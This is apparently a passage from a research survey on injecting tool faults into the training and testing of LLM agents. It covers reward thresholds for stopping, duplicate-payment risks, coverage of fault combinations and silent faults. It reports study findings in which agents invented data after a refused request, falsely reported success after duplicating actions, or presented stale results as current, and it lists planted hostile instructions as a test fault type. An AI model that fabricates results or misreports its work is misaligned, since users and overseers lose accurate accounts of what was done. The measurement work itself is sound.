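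Designers often inject only faults that leave the task solvable, as Wang and colleagues did for AgentNoiseBench. This is sensible in a test, because a failure is then evidence about the agent, but in training it creates a selection effect. Stopping always gets no reward, while another attempt might succeed, so the agent never meets a case in which reporting failure is the right answer.

A small calculation shows what it takes to correct this. Suppose that after some series of errors, the task is still solvable with probability s. Persisting earns 1 if the task is solvable and costs c if it isn't. Stopping earns b if the task really is impossible and nothing otherwise. Persisting is then better when

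$$s-c(1-s)>b(1-s),\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{b+c}{1+b+c}$$

If every training task is solvable, s is 1 and the agent should always persist. Adding impossible tasks lowers s, but if a justified stop earns no reward and useless attempts carry no penalty (b and c are both zero), the threshold is zero and the agent should still persist whenever it has any chance of success. If a justified stop earns as much reward as a completed task and useless attempts still carry no penalty, the threshold rises to one half.

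Chen, Nguyen and colleagues do include impossible tasks. In some of their training episodes the original tool still works, in others the agent has to switch to an equivalent one, and in others every route is blocked. The reward is up to 1 for completing the task and up to 0.3 for completing part of the required work, with deductions for long episodes and repeated calls. The agent earns nothing extra for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

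The researchers left out this reward on purpose. They feared that adding one would teach agents to stop too early, and the scoring programs of the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. They therefore don't claim that the agent learned when to stop from its rewards, since the instruction to stop came partly from its prompt. They also warn that training for persistence could make agents retry excessively against real services.

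The training helped on solvable tasks. With faults and the standard set of tools, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 20.1% of unseen tasks before training and 26.4% after it. A prompt listing alternative tools, recovery rules and past success rates raised the untrained model's figure to 36.9%, and combining the prompt with training raised it to 40.8%. Each model had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

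Premature stopping is a reasonable worry for an agent this weak. If a third of the tasks are impossible, and a justified stop and a completed task each earn 1, an agent that gives up on everything averages 0.33, while one that always tries and completes a fifth of the solvable tasks averages about 0.13. If the agent can't tell at the start which tasks are impossible, it may well learn to give up on everything first.

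With these numbers, always trying would be better than always giving up if a justified stop earned a reward below about 0.4. The designer could start there and raise the reward as the agent improves. The designer could also give credit only when the agent has tried the permitted routes and correctly states what blocked it. If the block is a refusal, one clear denial should be enough for credit, since requiring more would reward the agent for repeating a request that was already denied.

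An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from an impossible task if every attempt earns zero, because no attempt scores above the group's average. Rewarding an honest report can make the scores differ, but only if at least one attempt in the group ends with such a report.

A well-timed message can sometimes make an agent stop when it should, without training. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six small projects that required data from an online service, and had the service refuse access. With the ordinary error message, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with an 8-billion-parameter model and 50% with a 32-billion-parameter one. It invented the data and wrote a result file in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively. When the software added a note saying that retrying would not help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent told the user in all 12 runs and contacted the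 service only once in each.

The sample is small, and the note works only if the software recognizes the error. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the software gave correct advice for 29.8% of explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. Training would still have to cover most of the refusals that such rules miss.

### A payment that may have gone through

In the flight example, suppose that the payment call times out and that with probability p the payment went through anyway. A retry gains 1 if it was needed and loses 5 if it charges the customer twice. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of retrying without checking is

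$$(1-p)\times 1-p\times 5=1-6p$$

Retrying blindly is therefore worthwhile only if p is below 1/6. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so if a duplicate loses 50 instead of 5, p must be below about 2%.

Many training programs make p zero without anyone choosing that value. The simplest way to inject a timeout is to intercept the call and return an error in its place, so the payment never happens. AgentRobustBench does this in its tests. In the training program of Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, a call that receives an explicit error is never carried out. Under these conditions every retry is safe, and blind retrying is the best policy. If 30% of real payment timeouts follow a successful charge, blind retrying loses 0.8 points per timeout on average. A duplicate charge may also be hard to reverse, in which case the reachability condition in the theory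 of domain randomization fails.

Setting p to zero also discourages checking. Suppose that looking up the payment costs k and always reveals whether it went through. Checking first, and paying again only if necessary, is worth 1 − p − k. This beats blind retrying when

$$p>\frac{k}{5}$$

*Bench2Robust* reduces the reward by 0.02 for each step beyond the twelfth. With that penalty, checking is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.4%. If p is always zero, checking can only lower the reward, and an agent that already has the good habit of checking may lose it.

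The first remedy is to mix the outcomes, so that the program returns the timeout before the payment runs in some episodes and after it has gone through in others. The message must be identical in both cases, or the agent will learn to read the outcome from the wording. If the true value of p is unknown, it makes sense to vary it between episodes and include values on both sides of the threshold.

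*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) builds a test on this principle. The test simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and records every action that took effect. Nine recent models had to complete tasks while the test injected faults. The timeouts did not reveal whether an action had taken effect. When two situations differed only in that respect, a model's first step matched 87% of the time, about as often as in two runs of the same situation (82%).

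When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, six leading models repeated it in just 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. Removing that instruction made the weaker and faster models repeat more actions but didn't affect the strongest. Since the best models already check before retrying, careless fault training could make them worse. The study did no training, so it doesn't show how easily they would lose the habit.

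Checking fails when the original request is still on its way. The lookup correctly shows no payment, the agent pays again, and then the first payment arrives. The same six models duplicated actions in 56% of these episodes. The rate was 25% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Waiting a little didn't help, as all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the action still caused a duplicate.

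Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. Suppose a payment request is lost for good. An agent that always completes the task must eventually pay again, say within ten minutes. If the first request were instead delayed by an hour, the agent would see the same things for those ten minutes, so it would still pay again and the customer would pay twice.

Waiting works if the delay has a known limit. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, making the software wait two minutes before checking raised the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes.

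An idempotency key lets the service recognize a repeated request, so the agent doesn't have to wait. When every service accepted such keys, the models used them in 98% of episodes, and duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the tool, not the agent. A developer who controls the payment tool should add support for keys before training an agent to cope without them. Where that isn't possible, the training set needs to include late payments as well as lost ones and give the agent a way to ask for help.

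Asking for help was safer than relying on an unreliable check. The leading models duplicated 13% of the actions they could not look up, compared with 28% to 31% of those they could look up but not protect with a key. Without a lookup tool, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened, but when they had one, they trusted it even when its results were out of date. A lookup tool in the simulator should therefore sometimes return out-of-date results, as real ones do.

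The training score also has to come from the service's own records. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so a reward based on the agent's final message would count nearly all of those episodes as successes.

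## Sampling combinations of faults

Once the designer knows the right response to each fault, they have to choose which faults to combine in one episode. Suppose the flight-booking agent has 10 tools, and in each episode every tool is either healthy or in one of 6 fault states, such as a timeout or a truncated result. That makes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, configurations. At one episode per second, running each once would take almost nine years.

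Roboticists rarely count the combinations of values they randomize. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 quantities, and even two values for each would give about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations, so their object-pushing policy trained on almost none of them. It could still succeed because similar settings call for similar pushes. For many faults, no similar fault calls for a similar response, so the designer needs another reason to believe that a sample is enough.

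### Why a few hundred episodes can be enough

Majumdar and Niksic (2018), in *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*, studied databases that run on several computers at once, where the network can split in an enormous number of ways. A testing tool called Jepsen runs random operations while cutting random connections, and it often exposes a subtle bug within seconds. Majumdar and Niksic argue that this works because most of these bugs depend on only a small part of the configuration. For example, a bug may appear whenever two particular computers can't reach each other, whatever happens to the rest.

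For the flight agent, a comparable coverage goal is one pair of tools in one pair of states, such as a truncated flight search together with a payment timeout. Suppose a random episode covers any given goal with probability at least p. Then N independent episodes all miss that goal with probability at most (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is no more than e<sup>−pN</sup>. With G goals, the probability of missing at least one is at most G times as large. To keep it below ε, the designer needs

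$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln G+\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{p}$$

Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair has 7 × 7 = 49 joint states, for a total of 2,205 goals. If the program draws all seven states with equal probability, p is 1/49. For 99% confidence, ε is 0.01 and N is about 603. Triples of tools have 41,160 goals, each with probability 1/343, so covering them all takes about 5,225 episodes.

The number of configurations doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of goals appears only inside a logarithm. An agent with 100 tools has more than 10⁸⁴ configurations, but about 834 episodes cover every pair of states, because each episode covers many pairs at once.

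A planned list of tests can be shorter still. Combinatorial interaction testing uses covering arrays, which are tables of tests that include every combination of a chosen size at least once. For the 10 tools, covering all pairs takes at least 49 tests, because each test includes only one of the 49 joint states of any two tools. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives a rule of thumb that a practical table may need two or three times the minimum, or roughly 100 to 150 tests here. Random sampling takes more episodes but needs no planning.

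### The price of realistic fault rates

With equal probabilities, each tool works in only one episode out of seven, so on average between eight and nine of the ten tools are broken. If a task needs three working tools, all three work in one episode out of 343. Sampling this way may be acceptable for testing whether an agent stops safely, but the NoisyAgent results for constant noise suggest that it is a poor way to teach an agent to book flights.

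Suppose instead that each tool has a fault in 5% of episodes, with the six fault states equally likely. About 60% of episodes have no fault, and fewer than 9% have two or more. Any particular pair of simultaneous faults has a probability of (0.05/6)², or 1 in 14,400. Covering all 1,620 such pairs takes about 173,000 episodes.

| Fault rate per tool | Average number of faulty tools | Episodes to cover every pair of faults | Episodes to cover every triple of faults |
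|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 173,000 | 25.5 million |
| 20% | 2 | 10,800 | 399,000 |
| 86% (all seven states equally likely) | 8.6 | 588 | 5,066 |

The figures in the last row are slightly below 603 and 5,225 because they cover only combinations in which every tool in the pair or triple is faulty.

The designer can cover every pair in far fewer episodes by placing faults deliberately. If each episode contains a different pair from the list, 1,620 episodes are enough. But an agent that meets two faults in every episode may learn to expect faults everywhere and waste time on checks, so the training set also needs plenty of episodes without faults. A realistic score has to weight each kind of episode by how often it occurs in use.

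Independent draws also produce the wrong combinations of faults. If three tools each fail independently in 5% of episodes, all three fail in one episode in 8,000. If they share a server that is down 1% of the time, all three fail in at least one episode in 100. A simulator that draws the server's state first, and then each tool's state given the server's state, produces these outages at the right rate.

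### How many conditions does a failure need?

Covering every pair is useful only if failures depend on pairs. Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions it took to trigger known software failures. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

One study compared 329 error reports from a large NASA system that gathers and stores scientific data with earlier results. In a study of recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure required four conditions. In the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six. Across all the software reviewed, the most complex failures required between four and six conditions.

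These results support the optimistic answer, but they describe only failures that someone had found and explained. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls included enough information to count the conditions, and complicated failures may be more common among the other 233. On the other hand, some of the high counts for browsers and servers may be too high, because the researchers assumed that more conditions were necessary when a report was unclear.

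The US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn worked, now calls the pattern the "interaction rule". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, but warns that this may not find every defect. For neural networks, *TestifAI* (2026) describes the importance of small combinations as an assumption of the method. The pattern fits less well for the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, the closest thing to an agent in Kuhn and colleagues' comparison. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two classes of bug in the planner, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

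A language-model agent doesn't always respond to the same fault in the same way. If it mishandles a pair of faults only 20% of the time, one occurrence of the pair usually won't reveal the failure. Replacing p with 0.2p raises the number of episodes needed to see every such failure at least once from 603 to about 3,015.

Kuhn and colleagues also make an exception for software whose behavior depends on complex sequences of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where one such sequence made critical processes block one another. Long agent runs contain many of these sequences. In Li's payment tests, for example, whether an agent paid twice often depended on whether it looked up the payment before or after a delayed request arrived.

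Suppose a program injects exactly two faults into a run, at two randomly chosen calls, with six fault types to choose from. In a run of 12 calls, there are 2,376 possible combinations, and covering them all with 99% confidence takes about 29,400 runs. With 50 calls, there are 44,100 combinations, and covering them takes about 675,000 runs. Many of the call positions will be equivalent in practice, but the designer has to know which ones.

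When events can also overtake one another, the known guarantees are weaker. Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, give an algorithm that randomizes the order of messages between programs. If a bug requires d events in a particular order, one run finds it with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{w^2\,n^{\,d-1}}$$

where n is the number of events in the run and w is the largest number that could happen next at the same moment. With 50 events and w = 2, the guarantee is 1 in 200 for two ordered events and 1 in 10,000 for three. Each further event multiplies the number of runs by the length of the run. Majumdar and Niksic likewise warn that a small set of covering tests need not exist, and that their method doesn't readily extend to systems where each step determines which steps are possible next. An agent is such a system,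 since it chooses its own calls.

### A list that has to be complete

The formula also assumes that the simulator can produce every fault that matters. A fault it can't produce has p = 0, so no number of episodes will cover it.

A fairly complete list of explicit faults is conceivable because services document their error codes, but silent faults have no such list. If a flight search should return forty flights, an incomplete reply can omit them in about a trillion ways, before counting wrong prices or dates. Testers normally handle large sets of values by grouping those that should have the same effect. But whether two incomplete replies have the same effect depends on which flight the customer wants, so no single grouping works for every task.

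Three published catalogs of faults differ in size. AgentRobustBench has 22 types of fault and RetryRealistic has 9. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) has 12, which belong to a testing tool that records an agent's run with working tools, then replays the run with one tool response changed. A developer can then add a remedy, such as automatic retries, and run the agent against the identical fault to see whether the remedy works.

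| Fault or disturbance | AgentRobustBench | AgentCheck | RetryRealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server or network error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected credentials or permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rate limit | Yes | No | No |
| Malformed response | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changed data format | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missing resource, locked database or failed command | No | No | Yes |
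| Truncated data | No | No | Yes |
| Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | No | Yes | No |
| Hostile instructions or planted false claims | No | Yes | No |
| Changed wording, confusing tools or misleading costs | Yes | No | No |
| Reported success when nothing was saved | No | No | No |

Only the first three rows appear in all three catalogs. These rows are explicit errors, though the third sometimes covers refusals rather than faults. The catalogs barely overlap in their silent faults, and even a merged list would include no false report of success.

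The number of types is a poor measure of breadth. Only six of AgentRobustBench's 22 types change what a tool returns, and five of the others add a second tool with the same name, differing only in its description and parameters.

The omissions matter because agents do worst on silent faults. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents, built on four models, on 10 scenarios for each of their 12 types. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with explicit errors or changed formats, and 92% of those with hostile content. They passed only 47.5% of the scenarios with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current, although the tool's reply included the year.

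Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on outdated data fell from 4 to 3. Mazumder and Lia describe their findings as a hypothesis because they wrote the scenarios with defective data themselves but adapted many of the others from earlier benchmarks. The gap is large and appears for every agent, but part of it could come from how they wrote the scenarios.

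### What bug reports leave out

Drawing the list from real bugs should make it more realistic, but people report only the failures they notice. A crash produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a report, but when a tool returns an outdated price, the only sign may be a dissatisfied customer, whom nobody connects with the tool. Kraishan found that agents have a similar bias toward explicit errors, so a list built from their reports would also have too few silent faults.

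Turning a bug report into a test can remove more of the difficulty when the test adds an error message that the original failure lacked. Zhou and colleagues base their timeout on a bug in which a program had no time limit, so an agent could wait forever. In their test, the agent promptly receives a message that the time has run out. They base their malformed response on a bug in which the software silently dropped the tool call, but the agent in the test reads that the response "could not be parsed as JSON".

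Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected the faults for *Agent-Reflex* on a much larger scale. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510 were errors. A language model sorted the errors into eight families by their surface form. The explicit faults are therefore well grounded in observed behavior. But the list omits any wrong or outdated answers among the other 153,190 responses, because the model sorted only the errors.

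In AgentRobustBench, NoisyAgent and AgentNoiseBench, language models mostly vary faults within types that people chose. This produces far more variety than a fixed error message, but it adds examples of those types rather than new kinds of fault. Language models could in principle also propose faults that no bug report mentions.

Even within one type of fault, a model can repeat itself. Zhou and colleagues used an older model to generate typos because, they report, stronger models tended to correct typos silently or refuse to add them. Their prompt gave "teh" as an example of a common mistake. They print three short requests in full that contain "the", and the model changed it to "teh" every time. Three requests are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate how an example in the prompt can narrow the results.

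To test fairly whether models widen the list, engineers could ask them to propose faults without showing them the existing catalogs, then compare the proposals with a private record of real incidents, including silent ones that customers discovered. Proposals that match an incident but no catalog would be real additions. Using several different models would probably help, since Dong and colleagues warn that repeated samples from one model can cluster around its usual outputs. A designer can also use observed faults to estimate how often unseen ones will occur, which bears on the coverage claim.

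### One occurrence in a test, many in training

In a test, a single occurrence of a fault can be enough to reveal a bug. If the agent pays twice and someone notices, the developer can fix the bug. Majumdar and Niksic guarantee only that the tests create the right conditions, and leave it to the programmer to write checks that detect the failure.

In training, a model learns very little from one occurrence of a combination, because each update changes it only slightly. The 603 episodes that cover every pair of states include each pair about 12 times on average, and some perhaps only once. ToolRL-DR's training set had about 250 examples of each type of disturbance. At a fault rate of 5%, it would take 3.6 million episodes for every pair of simultaneous faults to occur 250 times on average. Nobody has shown that 250 is the right number, but training can require many more episodes than covering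 every pair for a test.

Dong and colleagues handle this by making faults much more common than in their logs. When they build their training data, they replace each tool response with an error with 20% probability, and they balance the eight families of errors so that the agent sees rare ones often enough to learn from them. A run with 12 tool responses therefore contains 2.4 faults on average, and 73% of such runs contain at least two. This produces combinations without planning them, but only among the eight families of visible errors.

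But training may not need every combination. An agent that has learned to wait after a rate limit and to try another search tool after one shuts down can probably do both in the same episode. A pair of faults needs its own training examples when the right response to both differs from the two separate responses put together. For instance, an agent should respond to a payment timeout with a lookup, but if the lookup returns outdated results, it should wait or ask for help instead. If the designer finds 40 such pairs, 250 episodes for each come to 10,000, far fewer than 3.6 million.

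The designer should count only the faults that the agent encounters. Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs, but in 118 of them the agent never made the targeted call, so the fault never occurred. Their truncation fault occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. If an agent uses both tools of a pair in only one episode out of ten, the real p for that pair is a tenth of the planned value, and covering the pair takes ten times as many episodes.

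## Matching faults to tasks and to the agent's own actions

A training set can cover every combination of faults and still pair them with the wrong tasks. In most fault injection, the fault doesn't depend on the task. AgentRobustBench puts its runtime errors on the first call of every task, and Dong and colleagues' program turns each tool response into an error with the same 20% probability. According to Woo and colleagues, the software behind Gaia2, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, gives each tool a random failure probability. MCP-Atlas is an exception, because its tasks run on live servers that return real rate limits and mismatched data formats.

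Independent draws suit the friction under a puck, which is the same wherever the target lies. In real software, the task affects which faults occur. For the flight-booking agent, the connections might look like this:

| Property of the task | Problem it makes more likely | Why recovery is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Search over many routes and dates | Timeout or truncated list | The agent has to split the search and combine the parts |
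| Passenger name with an apostrophe or accent | Unreadable or garbled record | Other tools may fail on the same name |
| Medical or child-travel record | Refusal | Repeating the request won't help |
| Many steps | Login that expires partway | Some changes have already gone through |
| Flight, hotel and car from one provider | Several tools down at once | The backup tool is down too |

A designer who injects refusals at random makes the same mistake, even though refusals are not faults. In every row, the property that makes the problem more likely also rules out an easy fix.

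The task also helps the agent infer the cause of a fault. Suppose that outages make 2% of all searches time out, and that another 30% of large searches time out because of their size. About 94% of timeouts on large searches then come from size, and the remedy is to search fewer dates at once. Timeouts on small searches all come from outages, so the remedy is to wait. If a training program injects timeouts at random, splitting a search works no better than repeating it, so the agent has no reason to learn to distinguish the two causes.

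### The error from assuming independence

Let x be a task from the operational profile, f(x) the probability that a fault occurs during it, and u(x) the probability that the agent then fails to recover. The share of tasks that fail because of a fault is the average of f times u, written E[fu]. By the definition of covariance,

$$E[f(x)\,u(x)]=E[f(x)]\,E[u(x)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x),u(x)\big)$$

A test that injects faults into every task at the average rate measures the average fault rate multiplied by the average chance that the agent fails to recover from a fault. The actual rate of unrecovered faults differs from this product by the covariance between the two quantities across tasks. When faults are more common on tasks where recovery is harder, the covariance is positive and the test underestimates the actual rate.

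Suppose that 90% of tasks are ordinary and 10% are difficult:

| | Ordinary tasks | Difficult tasks | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 2% | 22% | 4% |
| Chance of not recovering from a fault | 10% | 70% | 16% |
| Tasks that fail because of a fault | 0.2% | 15.4% | 1.72% |

Injecting faults independently at the average rate gives a predicted task failure rate of 4% × 16% = 0.64%. The true rate is 1.72%, 2.7 times as high, and the difference of 1.08 percentage points is the covariance.

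The mismatch also makes training less useful. In this example, 55% of real faults occur on difficult tasks, but only 10% of injected ones do. The agent therefore gets 90% of its recovery practice on tasks where it already recovers well.

A designer who knows only the overall fault rate can still bound the error. Injecting faults shows how often the agent recovers on each type of task. If all the real faults fell on ordinary tasks, 0.4% of tasks would fail, and if they all fell on difficult ones, 2.8% would. It is more honest to report that range than 0.64%.

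Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical programs such as flight controls safer, they proposed having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote. The plan's appeal rested on the hope that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that independent teams do not guarantee this. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs such teams might write that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random then fail together with probability

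$$E[\theta(x)^2]=\big(E[\theta(x)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(x)\big)$$

The failures are independent only if θ is constant, meaning that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two equally likely conditions. If each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other, each lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

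The discrepancy grows when failures are rare. One of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations uses a distribution they invented because nobody had measured a real one. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, but two programs fail together roughly 150 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bringing the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion would therefore take seventeen versions instead of five.

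Their extra term is a variance because the same θ applies to both programs, and a variance is never negative. An agent's fault rate and its difficulty of recovery are different functions, so their covariance can have either sign. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, similarly found that programs built by different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent programs would. For an agent, the covariance would be negative if most faults were rate limits on a popular search tool, which a short wait resolves. Independent injection would then overestimate the number of failures.

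One study suggests that the covariance is sometimes small. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examines Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks in ServiceNow, a commercial platform for company workflows. Successful and failed tasks had comparable rates of errors from the platform, and the agent generally recovered from individual errors. If hard-to-fix errors had clustered on certain tasks, the failed tasks would probably have contained more of them. The comparison doesn't cover silent faults, because a wrong result that looks normal doesn't count as an error.

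### Silent faults have to fit the task

A designer can attach the same timeout message to any call, but a silent fault has to fit the task, because a result can only be "plausible but wrong" in comparison with a right answer. Suppose a fault moves a customer's return flight three days earlier. The new date is plausible unless it falls before the outbound flight. A customer with a one-way ticket has no return date to change, and if the question is about baggage, the wrong date may do no harm.

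*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds silent faults to τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. The four types of fault move a return date earlier, change the payment category, replace an option of an ordered item, such as its color, or suppress a change to a reservation while still reporting success. For each fault, the benchmark specifies the affected fact, the false value and the observations that would refute it. The false value must matter to the task, and the agent must have a permitted way to discover the error before using the false value.

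These requirements ruled out many candidates. For ordered items, the team went through 84 candidates to fill a set of 30. Even a price that differs from the current catalog is not a clear contradiction, since the customer may have ordered before the price changed. And even when a fault is valid, what the agent will know depends on what it looks up.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, created task-specific faults by changing the agent's request instead of the tool's reply. After the model wrote its first tool call, but before the tool ran, the test program replaced one argument with a wrong value of the same kind. It changed London to Manchester, swapped one patient's identifier for another's, moved a date by 180 days, or replaced the right drug with a related one. The tool then returned a correct result for the altered request. The agent can detect this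 silent fault only by comparing the reply with its original request.

The study tested seven models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tools in 1,085 pairs of runs, with the swap in one run of each pair and not in the other. A program computed the right answers and checked both the tool calls and the final response. The swap raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

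That average understates the damage, because in many runs the altered call never executed. In 376 pairs, the run with the swap made at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. Among these, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents answered 277 of these tasks correctly without the swap and got 186 of those 277 wrong with it. Gurram treats this comparison as descriptive because it selects pairs by what happened after the swap.

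Agents often did not correct the fault. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

Gemini 2.0 Flash showed an increase of only 0.6 points, but it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the swap, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. It was also already wrong about 95% of the time. A robustness score based only on the change in accuracy would have rated it highly for not using its tools.

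Measuring the effect of a task-specific fault also requires a task-specific answer. Earlier versions of the study used language models to compare each response with a short task description, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". On the same 1,085 pairs, the measured increase with a panel of three such judges was only 2.5 points. The benchmark's stored solutions were also unreliable, since 360 of 945 contradicted the request the agent had received.

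The exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Most of the models are old, and the software around them did not show them how to format the tools' parameters, which caused many errors even without a swap.

### When the agent causes the error

Some errors depend on which agent makes the call. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, 4 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls failed, compared with 24 of 743 for a version of GPT-5.4 with the same tools. The second failure rate is about nine times the first, so no single injection rate would suit both. A tool that rejects a malformed call is working as documented, not faulty, but the agent still has to recover.

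Some failures also can't be predicted from the task or the agent alone. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open models on five benchmarks. On data-analysis tasks, Gemma 4 without step-by-step reasoning tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. It kept repeating failed edits, and one run lasted 786 turns. It averaged 109 turns on these tasks without reasoning and 18 with it. No other combination of model and benchmark produced a loop this severe.

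The wording of the request matters too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, describes a study in which models tended to invent missing details instead of asking the user for them. The effect of the request can also depend on the model, as in the figures on multilingual tool calling that Liu and colleagues cite. In English, DeepSeek V3.2 made errors in 10.0% of cases and Qwen3-Next-80B in 5.5%, but in Igbo DeepSeek's rate was 18.0% and Qwen's was 32.0%.

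The harness, the software that runs the model's calls, can change the errors even when the model and task stay the same. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 office and programming tasks. Qwen3.8-27B called unavailable tools 69 times in 261 runs with the Goose harness, and never in 261 runs with OpenCode. All but one of the 69 calls were for a file-reading tool that OpenCode has and Goose lacks.

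The same project shows how agents handle errors that were not deliberately injected. In a sample of 5,600 runs, they fully recovered from 655 of 729 tool-call errors, or 90%. They recovered from only 26 of 401 errors in saved files and records, such as missing files or duplicate changes. A language model labeled the errors. Two people checked 100 runs, and one agreed with the model on 97 of them and the other on 98.

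Timing may explain part of the contrast. A bad call usually produces a message while there is still time to act, but a missing file may be discovered only after the run ends. The figures don't show how common each error is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose a fixed mix of high-scoring and low-scoring runs.

Frequent calls can trigger rate limits, and retries can prolong an outage. Suppose a service can handle 100 calls a minute and normally receives 90. It goes down for one minute, and every agent whose call failed retries in the next. The service then receives 180 calls and rejects 80. If the rejected agents keep retrying every minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 calls a minute, and rejections continue for eight minutes after the outage. If the agents instead spread the 90 retries evenly over ten minutes, the service receives 99 calls a minute and rejects none. An agent trained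 on randomly injected errors can't learn to spread out its retries, because in training an immediate retry is as likely to work as a delayed one.

Robots also cause some of their own faults. A motor that works hard heats up and may lose power, gears wear out with use, and abrupt motor commands can break parts, as happened to the wheel on Xu and Tran's cart. But a physics simulator already calculates contact forces from the robot's movements, so it captures part of how these faults depend on the robot's actions. Heat and wear need separate models, as rate limits do for language-model agents.

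### Training on the model's own errors

A developer can also let the model supply the errors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, published in January 2026, start from a weakness of ordinary GRPO. It makes a failed call less likely but never shows the model how to continue after one. Their method, Fission-GRPO, adds a second stage of practice:

1. The model attempts a task eight times, and training updates it as usual.
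2. For each wrong call, the program adds an error message. If the format is wrong, it uses a fixed message. If the tool or an argument is wrong, a second language model writes a realistic message about that particular mistake.
3. The model continues eight times from the point just after the error, and training favors the continuations that score above their group's average.

The program works through the most recent errors first. Zhang and colleagues argue that collections of errors gathered in advance go out of date because a model makes different mistakes as it improves. Their main comparisons are with other reinforcement-learning methods, so they don't test this claim directly.

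On a multi-turn tool-use test, Qwen3-8B scored 42.75% after training with ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after training with Fission-GRPO. The success rate after an error rose by 5.7 points on average, while the success rate without any error rose by 1.75 points. On τ-bench's retail tasks, which use different tools, the score rose from 39.1% to 51.3%.

The extra practice after errors helped even when both methods made the same number of updates. Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and GRPO 41.75% after 432 updates each, and 46.12% and 43.75% after 312. When every error got the same generic message, Fission-GRPO scored 44.00%, so most of the 4-point gain depended on messages that fit the mistake.

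The model that writes the messages sees the correct call, so its messages could reveal the answer. Two people rated 100 messages and judged that 96% revealed nothing about it.

A more serious limitation is that every wrong call in this training produces an error message. A live weather service that receives "Manchester" instead of "London" simply returns the weather in Manchester. An agent trained only on mistakes that produce error messages may come to rely on those messages to notice its mistakes. The method also covers only faults that the model causes. A complete training set would also need faults from the service, such as a timeout on a correct call.

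### Randomizing the cause instead of the error

Peng and colleagues randomized the puck's friction, and the simulator calculated where the puck stopped from the friction and the push. They did not directly randomize whether it stopped short of its target. Designers of tool faults can do the same by randomizing the service's rules, such as its rate limit, how long a login lasts, the largest search it can complete and the characters it accepts in a name. In the formula for domain randomization, these rules are the settings μ, and the faults become part of what happens during the episode.

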